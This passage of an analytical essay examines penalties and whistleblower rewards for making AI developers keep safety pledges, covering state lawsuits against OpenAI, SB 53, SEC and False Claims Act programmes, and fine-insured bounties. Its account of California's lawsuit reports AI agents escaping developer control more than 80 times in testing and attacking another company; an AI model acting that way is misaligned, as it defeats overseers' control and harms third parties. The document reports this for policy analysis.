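Neither claim in the leading case about a frontier developer's broken safety assurances is brought directly under SB 53, the statute California wrote to make developers keep such assurances. The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and the state's introduction to its case does not mention SB 53. The state could still try to use SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law lets prosecutors treat a violation of another law as an unlawful business practice.

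California wants a court to order OpenAI to monitor its models and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the civil penalties would be $2,500 per defendant for each violation.

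OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though counting by customer would again give far more. The surrendered profits could also exceed that total, but the state would have to show how much OpenAI earned from carelessly testing models it had not yet released.

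OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying such incidents (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said it would keep working constructively with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

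The state's difficulty in getting information matters here as much as the penalty. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Even so, the figure of more than 80 incidents was higher than OpenAI's public disclosures or outside researchers had suggested, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The investigation uncovered breaches of control that outsiders had not known about, but it started only because the agents had attacked another company, and a skipped test would have given the state no such reason to investigate.

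The lawsuit also shows that authorities sometimes act against companies they depend on. California sued one of the two companies most responsible for its investment boom, but it mainly sought supervision and the return of gains rather than a ruinous fine.

### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida has asked for harsher penalties. Its Attorney General, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, mainly over alleged harm to users from ChatGPT. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the surrender of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

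On September 28 Uthmeier asked the court to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the motion argued that AI executives had themselves asked governments to restrain them. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models. The judge had not yet ruled on the motion when FOX 13 covered it in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

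If the order covered all of OpenAI's work, it could cost the company far more than any state fine. It would also give a single judge in one Florida county the heavy responsibility of halting a leading AI company.

No fine against a frontier developer under the EU AI Act has become public since the European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. A few months is too short to judge the Commission's willingness to impose fines, because its large antitrust cases often take years.

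### Moderate penalties that authorities actually use

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator whose only penalty is drastic will rarely be able to use it, and that companies know this. They describe a pyramid of responses, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and warnings, moves up to civil and then criminal penalties, and revokes the licences only of companies that still refuse to comply.

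A $5 billion penalty that the authority always imposes has the same expected value as a $20 billion penalty that it imposes a quarter of the time. With p at 5%, that value is $250 million. The smaller penalty also does less damage when the authority makes a mistake, and each use of it makes the next one more believable. If it led to shorter court fights, the authority could spend the time saved on inspections. If the authority always imposed the $5 billion penalty, raising p to 20% would be enough to offset the developer's gain.

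The best-known evidence for this approach comes from an experiment with offenders on probation in Hawaii. Judges in the HOPE programme answered every violation, such as a failed drug test, with a short, immediate stay in jail. Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman (2009) found that after a year, participants were 55% less likely than others on probation to have been arrested for a new crime. But a larger trial in four other states showed no overall reduction in rearrests. The success of reliable, modest punishment may therefore depend on who runs the programme and what else offenders receive.

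Laboratory evidence also gives some support to heavy penalties. Lana Friesen (2012) had participants decide whether to comply with a regulation, and varied the chance and size of the fine. Raising the fine deterred them more than an equivalent increase in the chance of paying it. However, a computer collected every fine that was due. The result is a reason to use heavy penalties where an authority will reliably impose them, but it gives little evidence of how well they deter when the authority might hold back.

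Penalties can also rise with each repeated offence, but theory gives this only limited support. In *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders*, Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1991) examine four cases that differ in what offenders gain. Harsher fines for repeat offenders may be best in one case and milder fines in another, while the best fine does not change in the other two.

Hidden breaches are rarely proven, so a scale of penalties that began with a warning would also waste a rare chance to punish one. The scale should start with a substantial fine and rise mainly for concealment, so that a developer that admits it skipped a test pays much less than one that forges the results. This difference preserves marginal deterrence, the incentive to choose the lesser breach.

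The first step could combine a $2.5 billion fine with the outside monitor described earlier, who raised p to 50%. If the fine were reliably imposed, the expected fine for the next breach would be $1.25 billion, more than the developer's gain. Before the monitor arrived, the expected fine was only $125 million, so this ladder does not deter the first breach.

Kaplow's *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* gives a further reason to spend more on enforcement, even for acts society would like to stop altogether. When deterring everybody costs too much, the people who still offend bear the risk of a heavy fine, and that risk is itself a harm. More enforcement can reduce the number of people who bear it, so it may be worth spending more than deterrence alone would justify.

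## How rewards change an insider's decision to report

An inspector has to search for a skipped safety test, but some of the developer's staff already know about it. If one of them reports it with evidence, the detection probability, p, can rise a lot without extra inspections. A whistleblower reward is money paid to an insider whose information leads to a penalty, usually a share of that penalty.

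### What an insider stands to gain and lose

Let L be everything the insider expects to lose by reporting: pay, career and friendships. Let M be the moral benefit, meaning what it is worth to her in money to have done the right thing. If w is the chance that her report leads to a penalty that the authority actually collects, a is her share, and F is the amount collected, she reports if

w × a × F + M > L.

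Suppose an engineer would lose $15 million by reporting, mostly in unvested shares and lower pay elsewhere, and values the moral benefit at $1 million. If w is 25%, she needs a reward of more than $56 million. If the reward is 10% of the penalty, the penalty must exceed $560 million. The $20 billion penalty in the running example would bring her $2 billion. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would bring her $300,000 even with a 30% share, which is worth $75,000 on average when w is 25%. A low legal cap therefore weakens deterrence both by limiting the company's penalty and by leaving almost nothing to pay informants.

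Few people would be risk neutral about staking a career on a 25% chance. Suppose the engineer has $20 million, including the $15 million she would lose, and values money logarithmically, like the risk-averse developer earlier. Leaving the moral benefit aside, she would need a reward of about $1.3 billion to make reporting worthwhile, compared with $60 million if she were risk neutral. But if job protection and help with legal costs cut her loss to $5 million, about $32 million would be enough. Protecting insiders can therefore encourage reporting more than raising the reward does, and it costs much less.

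### How many people know

If n insiders know about a breach and each independently reports it with probability s, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − s)^n. Even unwilling insiders add up:

| Insiders who know | Each reports with 2% chance | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 65% |
| 30 | 45% | 79% | 96% |

Suppose inspections still prove 5% of breaches, and a report leads to proof half the time. To raise p, the chance that a breach is proven, to 20%, somebody has to report about 32% of breaches. If there are ten insiders who decide independently, each needs only a 3.7% chance of reporting a given breach.

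If p rises to 20%, the break-even penalty falls from $20 billion to $5 billion, which the start-up with $10 billion in spare cash could pay. The reluctant authority described earlier, which would impose a $10 billion penalty in 60% of proved cases, would now deter the breach too, because the expected penalty rises from $300 million to $1.2 billion.

The developer can respond by telling fewer people. If only three of the ten know, p drops to about 10%. But such secrecy is awkward for a company, since a release normally involves many teams and some of them will ask for the test results.

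Insiders are also unlikely to decide independently. They hold shares in the same company, hear the same arguments from management, and may have been told about the breach because they seemed loyal. Suppose that in half of all companies nobody would ever report, and in the other half each insider has a 10% chance of reporting. The average chance per insider is still 5%, but with ten insiders the chance of at least one report is 33%, compared with 40% if they decided independently.

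Insiders may also wait for each other to report. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann, analyses situations in which everyone wants somebody to act but would rather it were somebody else. If reporting costs each insider half of what she thinks exposing the breach is worth, the chance of at least one report in the model's mixed equilibrium is 75% with two insiders and only 54% with ten. A reward makes waiting less attractive because only those who report receive it. Insiders' influence on each other can also help, since one resignation or complaint may encourage others to speak and to back up the first account.

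### The securities programme

The best-known American reward programme belongs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), someone who volunteers original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of what the SEC collects. Sanctions include surrendered profits as well as fines. SB 53's maximum penalty would fall just short of the $1 million threshold.

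In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 whistleblowers and refused awards to 275. The following year, it awarded over $158 million to 65 people, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). Those 65 people received an average of about $2.4 million each. The total varies a lot from year to year. It was about $600 million in 2023, when one whistleblower received $279 million.

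An average reward of $2.4 million would not persuade the engineer who stands to lose $15 million to report. Most SEC cases are also far smaller than the running example. In fiscal 2026, the SEC obtained $1.095 billion in total monetary relief, including $343 million in civil penalties (SEC, 2026).

The reward is a share of what the authority collects, so an insider at a company that cannot pay its penalties may get nothing. The SEC's 2025 report describes a whistleblower who explained complicated transactions, identified witnesses and saved investigators a great deal of time. The SEC had collected no money by the time of its final order, so it paid no award. Staff at a struggling AI developer could be in the same position, and they would know that before deciding whether to report.

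### Private suits under the False Claims Act

The False Claims Act goes further by letting a private person, such as a whistleblower, sue in the government's name, which is called a qui tam suit. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money, or avoids a payment owed to the government, must pay three times the damage plus a penalty for each violation.

The suit stays secret for at least sixty days while the Justice Department investigates. The department can then take over the case or let the whistleblower continue alone. A successful whistleblower typically receives between 15% and 30% of the proceeds.

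Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 of these suits in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments came from whistleblower suits. Some of the money may never be paid. The total includes judgments under appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against the drug maker Janssen, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026).

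A private suit over a hidden breach has the advantage of not depending entirely on the authority's willingness to act. If officials are too busy or too nervous to pursue a large developer, the insider can continue the suit without them. SEC whistleblowers cannot do this, because only the agency can bring the case that earns them a reward.

Defendants argue that this feature is unconstitutional because it gives the government's power to enforce the law to people the President neither appointed nor controls. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida agreed and dismissed a suit by Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who had accused her employer of defrauding Medicare, the public health insurance programme. The appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision on September 1, 2026. In *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), reproduced by Law.co, the court held that whistleblowers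 are not government officers who need a presidential appointment, because they do not hold a continuing position. Their role lasts for one case, pays only if the case succeeds, and cannot pass to a successor.

The court sent two other arguments back to the Florida judge, both about whether private suits take executive power from the President. Two more appeals raise the same issues, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. One is the Janssen case, which the Third Circuit has referred to mediation, and the other is before the Fifth Circuit. Three Supreme Court justices wrote in 2023 that there were "substantial arguments" against these suits, but in May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case about them.

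For now, qui tam suits are lawful, and Chenery (2026) notes in *What The 11th Circ.'s Qui Tam Ruling Left Unanswered* that the Eleventh Circuit has joined every other appeals court to consider the appointments question. A Supreme Court decision against these suits would leave programmes like the SEC's in place, because the agency itself brings the case. That model would be legally safer for a legislature that wanted to reward people for reporting broken safety pledges.

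### Who uncovers fraud

The best-known evidence that rewards matter comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. A wide mix of people, including journalists and industry regulators, exposed most of the others.

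In health care, the government pays many of the bills and employees can often sue under the False Claims Act. Employees exposed 41% of the health care frauds in the study, compared with 14% of those in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower said they were fired, left under pressure or had their job significantly changed after exposing the fraud.

The gap between 14% and 41%, though large, would not by itself raise p from 5% to 20%. If rewards explained the whole gap and everyone else caught as many frauds as before, total detection would be about 46% higher. In the running example, that would raise p from 5% to 7.3% and lower the break-even penalty to about $13.7 billion.

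This estimate could be too low for AI developers. Customers, short sellers and journalists can notice signs of accounting fraud, but almost nobody outside the company can notice a skipped test, so insiders are a larger share of the people who could detect one. The estimate could also be too high, because health care may differ from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards. And the study could only count frauds that somebody had exposed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected.

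### Whether reward laws reduce fraud

More reports do not necessarily mean less fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) tested for deterrence in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* Before Dodd-Frank passed in 2010, some states already had laws that could reward people for exposing frauds that hurt state pension funds, so the act changed less for companies in which those funds had invested. Compared with these companies, companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards became about 12–22% less likely to commit accounting fraud.

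*Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Jetson Leder-Luis, 2023) compares Medicare spending on services involved in several large whistleblower suits with an estimate of what it would have been without the suits. Settlements worth $1.9 billion led to savings of nearly $19 billion, mostly because other providers stopped billing in the same way. The average suit probably saves much less, because these suits were successful and concerned widespread practices. The savings reflect both the reward and the threat of triple damages, and the study cannot fully separate the two.

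Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a reward. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo had participants play employees who could report a manager for breaking the law at the public's expense. Offering money made them significantly more likely to report. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (2012), Maria Bigoni and colleagues let participants form illegal cartels. Waiving the fine for members who confessed reduced the number of cartels, but the ones that survived were more stable. When members could earn a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

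That second experiment gives some reason to think rewards can deter a breach that several people know about, since each of them has to worry that another will report it for the reward. But participants in a lab experiment risk a few dollars and never see each other again, while an AI researcher may be reporting her friends in a small field where a handful of companies do most of the hiring.

### False and worthless reports

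Rewards also attract people who have nothing useful to report. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The SEC can permanently ban anyone who files three or more frivolous award claims, and it banned five people that year. Whistleblower lawyers say AI is producing a surge of tips (Jarvis, 2026, *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*), which may make sorting them harder.

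A worthless tip wastes an investigator's time, but a convincing false one can lead to a wrongful penalty. In the earlier example with p at 5%, a penalty can deter cheats without driving honest developers away only if the chance of a wrongful penalty (q) is below about 0.8%. With p at 20%, q can be as high as 3.3%. So rewards can improve the scheme even if they lead to somewhat more wrongful penalties, as long as they also expose many more real breaches.

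In an experiment on job protection rather than rewards, Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider (2020) found that false reports can undo the benefit of true ones. When employees could get protection easily, they made more of both. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate any report, which weakened deterrence. Requiring factual evidence reduced the problem.

A reward tied to a collected penalty already discourages false reports to some extent, because they earn nothing unless they survive an investigation. The signed test log suggested earlier would also help, since an insider could point to a missing entry. Private suits need another safeguard, such as the government's power to step in and seek dismissal. In November 2026, *United States of America, ex rel, Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (Willett, 2026) upheld the dismissal of a whistleblower's suit about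 Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials. The government had first let her proceed alone, then stepped in to end the case over her objection, arguing among other things that her claims had no merit. A government could also use this power to protect a developer it favours.

### Waiting for a bigger fine

If the penalty grows while a breach continues, an insider who would receive a share of it as a reward may want to wait before reporting. With a penalty of $1 million a day and a 10% reward, each day of silence adds $100,000 to the reward. An insider who discounts future money at 15% a year, and is sure that nobody else will report, gains most by waiting almost seven years.

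Competition among insiders shortens the wait considerably. If other insiders report on average once every two years, and only the first to report gets the money, she does best to report after about eighteen months. The False Claims Act, for example, generally bars a second private suit based on the same facts. The SEC reduces awards for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025.

An engineer has little reason to wait when the breach is a single skipped test with a fixed penalty. Delay doesn't increase her reward, and the evidence weakens as messages disappear and colleagues forget. She may still wait for her shares to vest, but she would do that without a reward too. For continuing breaches, such as poor security around model weights, the law could base the reward on the penalty as it stood a few weeks after she learned of the problem.

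### Going outside before going to the boss

Companies often complain that rewards encourage staff to go straight to the authorities rather than report internally. This would be a loss for safety pledges, because a manager who hears about a missing test before release can still run it. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) studied nearly two million internal reports and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines.

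Most rewarded insiders seem to report to their own company first. The SEC said in several earlier annual reports that more than three-quarters of the insiders it had paid had raised their concerns internally. Its rules encourage this in two ways. Internal reporting can increase the award, and if an insider goes to the SEC within 120 days of reporting internally, the SEC treats her report as if she had made it on the earlier date.

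Legal protection, however, favors reporting outside the company. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager therefore takes a greater risk. A scheme for safety pledges should protect both internal and external reports from the start.

### Money and moral motives

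Some insiders would report out of conscience and may dislike being paid for it, or fear that others will think they did it for the money. In the decision model, the reward then lowers M, the moral benefit of reporting. For example, a $1 million penalty yields a $300,000 reward, worth $75,000 on average. If the offer cuts the engineer's moral benefit from $1 million to $500,000, it makes her less likely to report.

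Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) found signs of this in *The Incentives Matrix*, an experimental survey of more than 2,000 employees. When people thought the misconduct was very serious, a legal duty to report worked about as well as money. When they were less troubled by it, only a large reward made much difference, and a small one could be worse than none. But Butler, Serra and Spagnolo found that rewards did not substantially displace moral motives. In their study, the prospect of public judgement encouraged reporting only when the public understood the harm.

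That last result is a concern for AI safety because the public may not see the harm in skipping a technical test on a model that seems to work. Many AI researchers do, and some have given up valuable shares to speak freely. Rewards probably matter more for their colleagues who are uneasy about a weakened test but not outraged.

### When the fine becomes a prize

*The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1975) argues that letting private enforcers keep the fine undermines Becker's cheapest policy, which combines a very large fine with a low probability of detection, p. The large fine draws more enforcers into the search, which raises p well above the level the government wanted and eliminates the savings on enforcement. The right fine for deterring offenders is therefore too large as payment for enforcers.

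Mitchell Polinsky (1980) showed that private enforcement can also produce too little enforcement. Private enforcers care about the fines they collect, not the harm they prevent, so if offenders have little money, enforcers may not look for them.

The objection applies less strongly to employees than to professional investigators, because employees usually learn about a skipped test through their work, without searching for it. Extra detection is also welcome when the aim is to stop a breach altogether. The main danger is that a prize as large as $2 billion could tempt someone to forge evidence, or to quietly let a test lapse in order to report it.

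In Yehonatan Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), the reward has to make up for what the insider personally loses by reporting, but a larger reward also increases the risk of false reports. That risk is a reason not to keep raising the reward with the penalty once it is large enough to compensate the insider. The engineer needed a little over $56 million, so a reward capped at $100 million would be enough to persuade her even if the developer paid $20 billion.

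The SEC's whistleblower programme must award at least 10% of the money collected, and outside the smallest cases it may not reduce the percentage on the grounds that the sum is large. A $20 billion penalty would entitle the whistleblower to at least $2 billion, more than six times what the fund that pays the awards held at the end of fiscal 2025. A scheme built for rare, very heavy penalties would need to cap awards in dollars and guarantee a minimum for insiders whose employer turns out to have no money.

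## Whistleblower law and reward proposals for AI companies

If the engineer who knows about the skipped test works in California, her employer cannot legally fire her for reporting it to the state. But neither California law nor the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers would get her paid for the report. In the earlier decision model, both measures are meant to reduce L, what she loses by reporting, but they leave the reward at zero.

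### Protection in California

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law. The report can go to a government agency or to someone at the company with the authority to deal with it. Before SB 53, a company that skipped a promised safety test usually broke no law, so section 1102.5 did little to protect AI staff. SB 53 legally requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks, so section 1102.5 now protects any of their employees who report a breach, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

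This protection depends on where the developer made its pledge. If the promised test appears only in a separate voluntary policy, or in a commitment under the White House Accord, skipping it may be legal. To be protected, the engineer would then need reason to believe the company had broken some other rule, for example by making a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

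SB 53 also created extra rights for "covered employees", whom FindLaw's text of the law defines as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken the law. They may report it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate, but the law does not list journalists as recipients.

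Nobody knows yet how many people this definition covers. LawAI thinks it could include everyone who works on information security, or only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risks. Neither section protects contractors, although developers often use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An earlier draft of SB 53 covered contractors and unpaid advisers, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

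The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. LawAI points out that New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

A covered employee who suffers retaliation has fairly strong protection in court. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues. If she wins, the company may have to pay her legal fees.

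The shift in the burden of proof matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can hardly tell who is right about why she lost her job.

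The fixed penalty for retaliation is small. Under section 1102.5, an employer owes up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, and the money goes to the employee, according to FindLaw's text of the law. She gets it only if the company retaliates against her. In that case she can also sue for damages, which could be much larger if she lost valuable shares.

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report problems anonymously inside the company. The company must give the employee monthly updates and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any director accused in the report. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company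 punishes her.

### New York and Congress

In September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential online portal. According to Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, her office can already use the state's data security law and a federal anti-hacking law, and can enforce the RAISE Act from January 1, 2027. Mondaq's account mentions no payment for reports.

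No general federal law protects whistleblowers at private companies. Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as railroad workers and people who report securities fraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would extend protection to AI staff. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

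The bill would protect more kinds of reports than SB 53 does. Bullock and Arnold (2025) explain in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that it would cover reports of a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model. No contract could waive these rights. As in California, the bill would not protect disclosures to the media.

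The bill might still not protect an engineer who reports a skipped test. No federal law currently requires the developer to run the test, and if the model would have passed, there was no substantial danger to report. The engineer would then have to rely on California law.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to get his own bill through the Senate by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection can block. The bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500.

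### Rewards under other laws

Grassley's bill offers no reward, but an AI whistleblower might qualify for one under an older law, the False Claims Act. Legal 500 gives the example of a company that exaggerates its use of AI. A case closer to a broken safety pledge would be a developer that sold a model to a federal agency and falsely certified that it had run the promised tests. An employee could then bring a qui tam suit. If the developer sold the model only to private customers, the government would have lost no money, so the employee could not sue under the act.

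The securities programme could similarly reward someone who showed that a developer had lied to investors about its testing. It would be harder to apply to a developer that skipped the test and told investors nothing about it.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would give people who report illegal exports of AI chips a share of the resulting fines. A percentage reward works better there than under SB 53 because export fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. A smuggled shipment worth $100 million could bring a $200 million fine, and a 10% share would be $20 million. But the bill would not reward people for reporting a broken safety pledge.

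### A capped fine caps the reward

Suppose each AI law paid informants 10–30% of the penalty, as the securities programme does. These are the largest rewards they could offer:

| Penalty | Amount | Reward at 10% | Reward at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $300,000 | $900,000 |
| EU AI Act, developer with $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | $120 million | $360 million |
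| Running example | $20 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI shows what an insider can stand to lose. When he left in 2024, OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI backed down and apologised after the press reported on the agreements. In June 2024, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI.

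A reward of $300,000 would have replaced less than a sixth of those shares. A $2 million reward would require a penalty above SB 53's cap, about $6.7 million if the informant received 30% of it and $20 million if she received 10%. If she had only a one-in-four chance of being paid, the penalty would have to be between $27 million and $80 million for her expected reward to be $2 million.

Even a generous reward would not have helped Kokotajlo, because he wanted to speak publicly about risks that involved no violation of the law. SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities, but it does not address promises not to criticise the company publicly.

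### Thirty whistleblowers

There is little direct evidence on why people decide to report. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They recorded 58 details about each case from interviews and news reports, spending about 90 to 180 minutes on most cases.

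| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |
| Had feared retaliation | 43–83% |
| Had doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |

The ranges reflect missing information. The lower figure counts every unclear case as a no, and the upper one counts it as a yes.

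The engineer's fears of retaliation seem reasonable. Of the 30 whistleblowers, at least a fifth lost their jobs unjustly and four received death threats. Half reported internally first, but at least 83% eventually reported outside the organisation, so it seems that many reported to their managers and then gave up on them.

The figures on motives are less informative than they look. Only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so it isn't surprising that few acted for money. The sample also includes only people who came forward, so it leaves out the people a reward is supposed to reach, such as colleagues who would have reported for $10 million but not for free. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their method has this limitation, though they looked for evidence about colleagues who had stayed silent.

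They also acknowledge that their sample favours famous and successful cases. Only 13% of the whistleblowers sought anonymity, for example, but people who remain anonymous are less likely to become famous. In 80% of the cases, the wrongdoing was ongoing, and it typically lasted about three years. That gives an insider far more time to gather evidence than a test that staff skip in a single week.

Beri and Baker recommend a dedicated AI whistleblower office that would accept anonymous tips, pay rewards, and have enough staff to investigate. They would also protect informants from retaliation, with witness protection for those threatened with violence, and suggest special visas for informants from abroad. They think informants should receive a larger share of the penalty than the securities programme's 10–30%, unless penalties are high enough to make up for a smaller share. Under SB 53, though,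 even the whole penalty would be only half of what Kokotajlo put at risk.

Beri and Baker warn that introducing a very generous reward programme all at once might give companies an excuse to resist audits. They suggest that phasing it in may work better.

### Paying from a separate fund

A legislature could avoid the cap by paying rewards from a separate fund, perhaps financed by a yearly charge on frontier developers. The fund could pay as soon as the breach was proven, even if the authority had not yet collected a penalty. Insiders at cash-strapped developers would then have the same incentive to report as insiders at rich ones.

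The engineer who stood to lose $15 million needed a reward of more than $56 million when her chance of receiving it was 25%. If the fund pays whenever a report leads to proof, and half of all reports do, she needs a little over $28 million. If six developers together commit about five breaches a year and 20% are proved, the fund would make about one payment a year, costing less than $5 million per developer.

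However, a reward larger than the fine encourages collusion. With a $1 million fine and a $28 million reward, a developer could stage a breach, have an employee report it, and split the $27 million profit with her. Beri and Baker therefore say the reward should always be smaller than the penalty.

The fund could instead repay only what the employee had lost in pay and shares, which would leave nothing to split. But it would also have to compensate people whose honest reports failed. If the engineer got her money back only when the authority proved the breach, she would still expect to lose $7.5 million, far more than the $1 million moral benefit. Paying for failed reports would attract weak ones, so the fund would need staff to check whether each person had reasonable evidence.

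And a fund does nothing about the developer's own penalty, which SB 53's cap would keep far below the gain from skipping the test.

### Fine-insured bounties

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical way to pay informants. Overcoming Bias' *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, a post on his blog, would hand most of the detection and punishment of crime to private companies. He later called the system "fine-insured bounties". Suppose bounties raise p to 20%, so that a fine just over $5 billion is enough to deter the breach in the running example. The scheme would then work as follows:

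1. The law requires the developer to buy insurance that covers the $5 billion fine.
2. The insurer sets the premium and decides what the developer must do to get it, such as keeping test logs that the insurer can inspect.
3. Anyone who finds evidence of a breach can take it to court as a bounty hunter, at their own expense.
4. If the court finds that the developer broke its pledge, the insurer pays the fine, and the successful hunter receives a bounty of, say, $100 million.

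The insurer then has a strong reason to watch the developer. If it sees a 20% chance that the developer will cheat, it expects to lose $200 million and has to charge at least that much. If good logs bring the chance down to 1%, the premium can fall to about $10 million. A developer that keeps its testing secret therefore pays a higher premium, whether or not it cheats. The scheme would also deal with judgment-proof developers and hesitant regulators, because a solvent insurer owes the fine and private hunters bring the cases.

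A short LessWrong post, *fine insured bounties as ai deterrent*, applies Hanson's idea to AI, though it aims to stop AI development altogether and calls itself a "hare-brained scheme". In its example, Arkansas imposes a $1,000 fine on anyone who advances AI and gives the money to whoever turns them in. Each additional co-worker would then be another potential informant, and insurers could charge more to people who buy a lot of AI chips.

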